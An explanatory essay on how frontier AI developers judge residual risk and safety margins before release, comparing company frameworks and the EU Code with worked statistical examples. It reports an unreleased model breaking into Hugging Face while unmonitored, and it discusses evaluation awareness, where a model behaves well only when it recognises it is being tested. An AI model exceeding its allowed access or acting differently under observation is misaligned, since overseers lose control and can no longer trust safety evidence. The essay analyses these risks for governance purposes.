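# Residual risk in frontier AI releases after a safety margin has been shown

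## How a frontier model is cleared for release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best models already in use. Lawmakers instead use the amount of computation used in training, because it is easier to measure than capability. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and under the EU AI Act of 2024, regulators presume "systemic risk" above 10²⁵.

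A frontier model that can help a chemist plan a synthesis or a security team find holes in its own software can also help a poisoner or a thief. Before release, the developer therefore estimates how much severe harm the model could lead to and compares the estimate with a limit. If the estimate is comfortably below the limit, the developer has a safety margin. Some danger, called residual risk, remains even then because estimates contain errors and safeguards sometimes fail. The person who decides whether this risk is small enough usually works for the company that wants to sell the model.

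### Forms of release

Internal use begins when a company's staff, or software agents running inside the company, start working with the model. Outsiders cannot yet misuse it, but the model can already do damage. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate safeguards for each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders have access.

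In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps and uses evidence from a small group to inform the next step. Early users do not always face the tightest controls. Anthropic (2026) described plans from 2024 for tiered access, in which it would check a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. It could then adjust its standard safeguards for that partner, with the vetting making up for the looser filter.

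In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model through an app or a programming interface. The weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, stay on servers the developer controls. The developer can still watch traffic, tighten filters, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether. It loses most of this control if it publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An argument for publishing weights therefore has to be based on what the model could do after someone has removed its safeguards.

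A company can hold back one form of release while others continue. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Internal use continued, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

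### What "safe" means

Engineers use the word "safe" more narrowly than the public does. The standard reference is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people drafting safety standards for products of every kind. Its central definitions, slightly shortened, are these:

- **Hazard:** a potential source of harm.
- **Risk:** the probability of harm combined with its severity.
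- **Tolerable risk:** the level of risk that people accept in a given context, on the current values of society. "Acceptable risk" means the same thing.
- **Residual risk:** the risk that remains after measures to reduce it.
- **Safety:** freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

If a model contains the knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen, that knowledge is the hazard. The probability of harm depends on how many malicious people can access the model, how often they get usable instructions from it, and whether anyone, such as a laboratory supplier that screens its orders, can still stop the attempt. The severity depends on the pathogen. A filter on the model's answers lowers the probability of harm but doesn't change its severity.

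A safe product still carries risk under these definitions. ISO/IEC state that all products and systems include hazards and therefore some residual risk. They advise against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds nothing, since readers may take it for a guarantee, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example. Calling a frontier model safe in this sense means that its residual risk is no higher than the tolerable level, so the claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies that level.

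The ISO/IEC guide gives no number for the acceptable level of risk. The considerations that can determine it include the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost effectiveness. ISO/IEC also call for reviewing the level when new technology or knowledge makes further reductions affordable. In frontier AI, the developer mostly chooses its own risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it is prepared to accept, and it is an open question how far that choice reflects anyone else's values.

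Guide 51 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because even well-designed guards can fail and users ignore instructions. For an AI model, leaving dangerous material out of the training data would be the closest equivalent to safe design. Filters and monitoring are guards. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests falls between the two because it changes the model itself, but users can sometimes prompt the model into complying. Much of what AI companies rely on is therefore what safety engineers consider second best.

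### The documents that govern release

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that developers should write down how they would keep the risks of their models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published such a policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Three company frameworks and one European document come up often in debates about release.

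Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it.

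Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories with two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reported that the reason was that the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI still used the Critical threshold in September to judge its new model, Astra.

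Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The framework is built around capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no further measures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the stricter security standard against misuse but calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

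The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, with a safety margin, and to report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one signatory applies these commitments, with separate steps for identifying risks, analysing them and determining whether they are acceptable.

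### From the first tests to the decision

The frameworks differ in wording, but developers usually follow the same steps. They identify the risks, test the model's capabilities, compare the results with thresholds, add safeguards, reassess the risks, and then decide whether to release the model.

Developers identify risks by writing threat models, which describe who or what would cause harm and how. One of Anthropic's threat models covers people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known type of biological or chemical weapon. Another covers a team that has millions of dollars and lacks only one of the perhaps few hundred experts in the world who could design a new type. The threat models shape the rest of the process, because a developer is unlikely to test for a danger it has not thought of.

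Testers then try to find out what the model can do by asking it expert questions or giving it long tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. They often use a version without trained refusals, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, though it thought they were unlikely to have substantially understated what its models could do.

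Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Most thresholds describe what a model could do in the world and don't correspond to any single test score. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattack. Two weeks and several evaluations later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, which placed it at that level. Other comparisons remain unclear. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that ruling this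 out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If a model crosses a threshold, or comes too close to one, the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 plan for its stronger standard had four layers: access controls, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers in real time), slower monitoring that examines conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions). Separate security measures protect the weights against theft. Safeguards can require extra computation, about 20% in the case of OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models, according to Constantin. That monitoring aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

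The developer reassesses how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. It may present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by tests or experience that a critic can challenge separately. Anthropic's reports have this structure whether or not they are called safety cases. The part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on harmful action by the models themselves makes eight claims. The third is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment (goals or behaviour at odds with what their developers intended) that appears in most situations. Four claims support it, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and alignment tests. Each alone supports only a judgement of "unlikely"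 or "somewhat unlikely".

Combining modest pieces of evidence in this way is sound as long as they do not share a flaw, but they might. A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in the alignment tests for that reason, and its predecessors could have done the same in theirs. That would weaken two of the four pieces of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

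At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on release. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that also approves the choice of outside reviewers. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if its case relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In both companies, the people who make the final decision on release are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

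Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a regular schedule rather than for each model. It analyses a new model separately at public release only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Many smaller upgrades are therefore released on the basis of an argument written for an earlier model.

### Which harms the frameworks cover

All of these documents are about rare and very large harms, though they cover them unevenly. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to describe harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

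| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, two thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control, misalignment | Yes | Under study, no threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate category |
| Large-scale manipulation | No threshold | No | Yes | Yes |

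As the second row shows, Anthropic's policy has no threshold for the ability that made OpenAI slow its work on Astra. Anthropic can still hold a model back because of that ability, since it has reserved the right to pause in any circumstances, but the policy does not require it to.

Manipulation is the most contested omission. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework but dropped it in 2025, saying that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that much of the answer to persuasive AI has to come from society at large, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. The disagreement is partly about whether harm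 counts as severe when it builds up through millions of small changes of mind rather than a single event. OpenAI does cover harmful manipulation in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with European and Californian rules in mind.

All four mostly leave out everyday harms, such as fraud against individuals, biased decisions, lost jobs and users' unhealthy attachment to chatbots. A model can pass every threshold test in its developer's framework and still cause these harms. Developers address some of them through usage policies and separate research, as Anthropic says it does.

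## What a safety margin is and what it can prove

A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between the estimated danger and the limit to allow for error and change. The idea comes from structural engineering, where people have argued for decades about what such a margin achieves.

### Safety factors in engineering

Engineers usually express the reserve as a safety factor, which is the largest load a structure can take without a specified kind of failure, divided by the largest load it will meet in use. If a bridge can carry 200 tonnes and the heaviest traffic weighs 100, the factor is 2. Strictly, a margin is the difference between the two loads, here 100 tonnes. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) gives the minimum distance between aircraft in flight as an example. Each factor covers only one kind of failure, so a bridge may need separate factors for permanent bending and metal fatigue.

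Probabilistic design starts from the chance of failure instead. The engineer describes load and strength as ranges of possible values and calculates how often the load will exceed the strength. Suppose the bridge's strength exceeds its load by 100 tonnes on average, and the difference follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 25 tonnes, the bridge fails in about 1 case in 32,000. With a standard deviation of 50 tonnes, it fails in about 1 case in 44. The safety factor, calculated from average load and strength, could be 2 in both cases.

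Engineers still use safety factors despite this apparently strong argument for dropping them. Hansson lists five things they cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can describe the variation in loads and materials, but there is often too little data at the extremes. Two standard curves can fit the same measurements of a material and still give very different estimates of how often a very weak piece occurs. The other three are errors or gaps in the analysis, and it is hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

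Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

Doorn and Hansson conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves, but uncertainty limits its usefulness in most applications.

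One weakness of safety factors is that nobody can read the level of risk from them. Toxicologists set the acceptable daily intake of a food additive by taking a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals and dividing it by 100. The usual explanation is a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people, and another 10 for differences among people. In his encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Hansson points out that this cuts the risk a hundredfold only if risk is proportional to dose. The relationship at very low doses is always unknown, so the exact effect of the factor is unknown too. Reserves also have drawbacks, as with a tree whose thick trunk lets it survive storms but which may lose the light to a taller, more slender neighbour.

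### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code applies the idea to frontier AI in Measure 4.1, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. For each main risk, a developer that has signed the Code defines tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though the developer may add other metrics, such as its estimate of the risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must suit the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

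- the sources of risk, since a model can become more capable after the assessment
- the assessment itself, since testers may have under-elicited the model, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, since someone may get around them, switch them off or subvert them.

These areas overlap with the engineers' list. A model that gains abilities after testing is like a bridge that meets heavier traffic, and a filter that fails under attack is like weak steel. Under-elicitation is an error in the analysis. Unknown failure modes have no separate heading, although "uncertainties" is broad enough to include them.

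The Code does not set the size of the margin. Under Measure 3.4, the risk estimate does not have to be a number, and a developer may rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical". Nobody can check whether the gap between those two ratings is large enough to absorb a threefold error. This flexibility has some merit, because a single figure for pathogens, cyberattacks and manipulation would be arbitrary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Still, the mention of past accuracy suggests one way to choose a size. A developer whose earlier estimates had turned out three times too low would have reason to keep at least a threefold margin.

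Measure 7.2 covers the Model Report, which the developer must send to the AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer might write that its justification fails if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every kind of request, or if the model gains access to laboratory equipment. If one of those conditions occurs, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must send the justification and the conditions without delay in an interim report.

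Listing in advance the conditions that would undermine a company's safety case may do more good than describing the margin, because a company that has put them in writing will find it harder to explain them away if they occur. However, the public gets less information than the AI Office. Under the *Code of Practice* (2025), developers publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "as necessary".

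### Three quantities called a margin

In discussions of AI safety, "margin" can refer to at least three different comparisons. The figures in this table are illustrations.

| Name | What the developer compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability margin | Tested ability with a capability threshold | The model solves four-hour hacking tasks, and the threshold is eight hours |
| Safeguard margin | Strength of the safeguards with the strength needed | The model answers 1 in 100 forbidden requests, and the limit is 1 in 20 |
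| Risk margin | Estimated chance of severe harm with the risk tolerance | The estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 |

Only the risk margin directly concerns whether the residual risk is tolerable, and it is the hardest margin to establish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks typically don't set explicit quantitative risk thresholds, whereas risk management in aviation and nuclear power does. Without such a threshold, a developer can measure the model's abilities or its safeguards but has no fixed level of risk against which to measure a risk margin.

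The eight-hour threshold comes from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers. It suggests placing the threshold for cyberattack at the point where a model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A model that manages only four-hour challenges is below the threshold by a factor of 2, but that does not mean it carries half the risk. Its skills might be nearly useless against a well-defended bank but sufficient against a thousand small clinics. METR notes that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found a similar gap in company policies, many of which did not explicitly link capabilities to their potential impact.

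A safeguard margin can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that xAI set a limit for biological and chemical risks under which its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. A model that answered only 1 in 100 would have a fivefold margin. But if someone tries 100 wordings and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer is 63%. The institute also found that xAI had not tied the limit to any specific threat scenario, so it is unclear how much harm an answer rate just under 1 in 20 would permit. Filters also offer no protection against attacks that bypass them, such as stealing the weights and running the model without a filter.

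A developer can also have a risk margin with no capability margin left. OpenAI's Astra crossed the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack, so it has no margin below that threshold. The risk could still be tolerable if few people had access and the safeguards worked well enough, but the argument would rest almost entirely on access controls and safeguards. The EU Code helps expose this dependence by requiring developers to compare, in the Model Report, the risks with safeguards in place and the risks with the model fully elicited. If the risks are far higher with the model fully elicited, the margin depends heavily on the safeguards working.

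A real margin on each risk does not guarantee a margin on the overall risk. Suppose the tolerance for all severe harm together is 1 in 10,000 a year and a developer finds ten separate risks, each at 1 in 50,000. Each risk has a fivefold margin, but together they come to about 1 in 5,000, twice the tolerance. The Code calls for developers to judge the overall risk as well as each individual one. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks concentrate on individual risks and often omit how to combine them or leave it implicit.

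### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a developer sends 300 dangerous requests to a model and its safeguards stop every one. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 300 tests to miss it. If each request gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring:

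(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. For 300 tests, that is 1%. A model that let through 1 dangerous request in 100 would pass all 300 tests about one time in 20. The true rate may well be lower than 1%, but the tests cannot rule out rates up to about 1% with 95% confidence.

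The number of tests needed grows quickly as the target gets stricter. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the developer wants a tenfold margin, it needs about 300,000. One failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to roughly 4.7/n, or about 1.6% for 300 tests.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If testers take 30 basic attacks and reword each one ten times, the 300 results may contain little more information than 30 would, and the bound from 30 clean tests is about 10%. Real attackers also search for the weakest spot and return to it once they find it, rather than drawing requests at random from the developer's test set. Evaluation awareness is a more basic problem, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of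 tests.

Testers can automate hundreds of thousands of requests to a filter, but they cannot run 30,000 realistic attempts to make and use a biological weapon. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, a developer therefore has to combine test results with judgements about how many people will try, how much help they need and what else might stop them. Tests can put an upper limit on the probability of one step, such as getting past the filter, but the overall estimate depends on whether the analysis is right.

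### When the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem for catastrophes with very low estimated probabilities. Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. When an expert report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, they argued, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

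P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the probability of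 a black-hole disaster at the collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far greater.

The same formula can be applied to an AI release with a tenfold risk margin. Let the tolerance be a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm and the developer's estimate 1 in 100,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong, and that the true rate in that case is 1 in 100. The expected rate is:

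(0.95 × 0.00001) + (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00051

The expected rate is about 5 in 10,000, or five times the tolerance. About 98% of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so a wider estimated margin would barely reduce it. If the developer improved its estimate to 1 in 10 million while the chance and consequences of error stayed the same, the expected rate would still be about 5 in 10,000.

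The developer could get below the tolerance by reducing the chance of a faulty analysis from 5% to under about 0.9%. It could also leave that chance at 5% and limit the damage if the analysis is faulty, in which case the true rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 550. Safeguards that do not depend on the original analysis, such as close monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model quickly, serve the same purpose as Hansson's lifeboats.

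A second analysis can also help if it fails for different reasons. If two independent analyses each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If the low estimate holds whenever at least one of them is sound, the expected rate falls to about 3.5 in 100,000. But if both analyses rely on the same tests, and there is a 1% chance that the model recognized them as tests, that flaw alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected rate, which uses up the whole tolerance.

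One objection is that the estimate could be wrong in either direction, so the true risk might be lower. Ord and colleagues accept this in general but reply that a very low estimate can't fall much further. In the AI example, the true risk could be at most 1 in 100,000 below the estimate, whereas an error in the other direction would make it a thousand times the estimate.

The 5% chance of error is the weaker part of the calculation because it is an assumption. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected rate would be about 2 in 100,000, well within the tolerance. A critic could block any release by insisting on a high enough chance of error, just as a company could use a low one to approve almost any release. A record of how past assessments turned out would give both sides a better basis for the estimate. That record is short for frontier AI, but it already includes OpenAI's underestimate of the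 model that broke into Hugging Face, so 5% is hard to dismiss.

### Whether developers keep a margin

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported that developers "often fail to incorporate safety margins" of the kind regulatory documents call for. They concluded that these developers were not accounting for uncertainty in their assessments, the effectiveness of their safeguards or unexpected changes in the sources of risk. Most of the company policies they cited were from 2025.

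Other reviews from that period had similar findings. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the policies of eight developers with Measure 4.1. Its entries for the five that had published a framework describe thresholds but don't mention a margin. It found no public framework from the other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover much more than margins, and the reviewers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

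At least one company has written a safety margin into its policy. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, provided for early warning tests with a "safety buffer" before a model reached a dangerous capability level. The company could change the alert threshold if faster progress made the buffer too small. This is a capability margin, which is not enough on its own to determine how strong the safeguards should be or how much risk remains.

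Later frameworks deal with the subject more directly. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, has separate steps for assessing risk before safeguards, assessing residual risk after them, and deciding whether to accept it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept residual risk. It treats the abilities found in a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also reports having treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

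OpenAI's approach improves on waiting for proof of danger because doubt leads to stricter treatment. But its passage on accepting risk does not specify the size of the margin, and neither does the matching passage in METR's template, which closely follows the wording of the Code. A company could adopt that language without deciding how much error its margin should cover. Treating a doubtful model as over the threshold also determines only which tier of safeguards it needs, so the developer still has to decide how far those safeguards should exceed the minimum.

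## How developers set a margin below a dangerous capability

Developers need stronger safeguards in place before a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold, so they want a warning while it is still some way below. They have tried leaving a gap in the computing power used for training, setting an alert at a lower test score, and applying the stronger safeguards to any model they cannot show to be below the threshold.

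### A buffer in computing power

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, measured the safety margin in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its algorithms get three times as much out of each operation, effective compute rises ninefold. The policy called for a sixfold buffer, so the tests had to give a warning while a model still had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

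Anthropic had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. The buffer between the warning level and the threshold had to be larger than the fourfold step. Otherwise a model could cross both between tests.

How long a buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, the time t in which it grows sixfold is given by:

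10ᵗ = 6, so t = log₁₀ 6 ≈ 0.78 years

That is a little over nine months. Some of that time passes before anyone knows the model has reached the warning level, because it can narrowly miss the level in one test and reach it the next day. Faster growth shortens the time further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year as an example of a normal pace. At double that pace, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). The table shows how much of a sixfold buffer would remain for preparing safeguards if the warning came as late as possible. The 2024 schedule allowed six months between tests instead of three but kept the fourfold limit.

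| Growth in effective compute | Buffer lasts | Time left, 2023 test schedule | Time left, 2024 test schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 81 times a year | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months |

A developer could easily calculate the buffer if it knew how much effective compute would produce the dangerous ability, but it has to set the buffer before anyone has observed that point. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

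Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same month. The new policy called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities, along with a case that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a fair reason, but the change also made the policy harder to violate. Anthropic could report a shortfall in 2024 because the old policy had named a number, and it is much less clear what would count as failing to be "sufficiently far". The assumption of smooth progress has also become less certain. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said one limitation of its argument about misalignment was that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

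### An alert level below the threshold

Google DeepMind expresses its safety buffer in test results. It sets a threshold, which it calls a critical capability level, by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and working out the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It then chooses tests of related skills and sets an alert level on them. A model that stays below the alert level should not reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

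The right alert level depends on how fast the ability grows, how often the developer tests and how long it needs to prepare. Take the eight-hour hacking threshold from METR's template, and suppose that the length of task a model can manage doubles every three months. If the developer tests every three months and needs another three to prepare its safeguards, the model could double its ability twice before they are ready:

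alert level = 8 hours ÷ 2^((3 + 3)/3) = 2 hours

If the doubling time falls to six weeks, the model could double its ability four times in the same period, and the alert level has to fall to half an hour. Doubling the pace of progress therefore raises the required margin from fourfold to sixteenfold. A developer that keeps its old alert level as progress speeds up is losing margin.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for the company's first cyberattack threshold, which describes a model that could cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The model had not reached the threshold itself, but the company thought later versions might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. It still made the model generally available, which is consistent with an alert's purpose of starting preparations.

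Anthropic has no lower level of this kind for automated AI research. Version 3.4 of its policy suggests that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder versions of the required measures, but it doesn't define any.

### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

An alert level depends on tests to detect when a model has reached it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute critique of five company frameworks, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves a task has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt, given it too few attempts or left out a tool it needed.

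Allowing more attempts can greatly raise a model's measured success rate. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who can recognise a working answer and tries ten times would have that 65% chance of success, but a developer that allows one attempt per task would record 10% and may conclude that the model is well below the alert level. Anthropic's early evaluations sometimes lacked repeated sampling or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

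Such improvements, like a new prompt or a better set of tools, can use up part of a margin without any increase in training compute. The original three-month interval between tests was meant to catch this, but good elicitation takes time. In 2024, Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval should produce more accurate results, but the model can change more between tests. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute rises by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

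Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models solve so much of a test that greater ability would hardly change the score. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. But METR could not establish an upper bound and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

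METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on past trends, since the results were consistent with roughly normal progress, and on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. This was reasonable, but a trend is a weak substitute for a hard test for judging whether progress has sped up. A model that had improved much faster than expected could have scored similarly on the tasks near the top of the scale.

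### Treating the threshold as crossed

When tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, a developer can apply the stronger safeguards instead of waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the weaker standard because it could still rule the threshold out for that model. OpenAI later took a similar approach with its Astra model before tests confirmed the model's abilities.

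Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, the layered safeguards it planned in 2024, are expensive, but a company can add them and still sell the model. The method would be much harder to follow if the stronger standard required the company to stop selling the model.

A precautionary decision also leaves the company free to define what the stronger standard requires. On May 14, 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to keep out sophisticated insiders. It explained that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The reasoning is plausible for that threat, but a standard changed just before it takes effect gives less assurance than one settled in advance.

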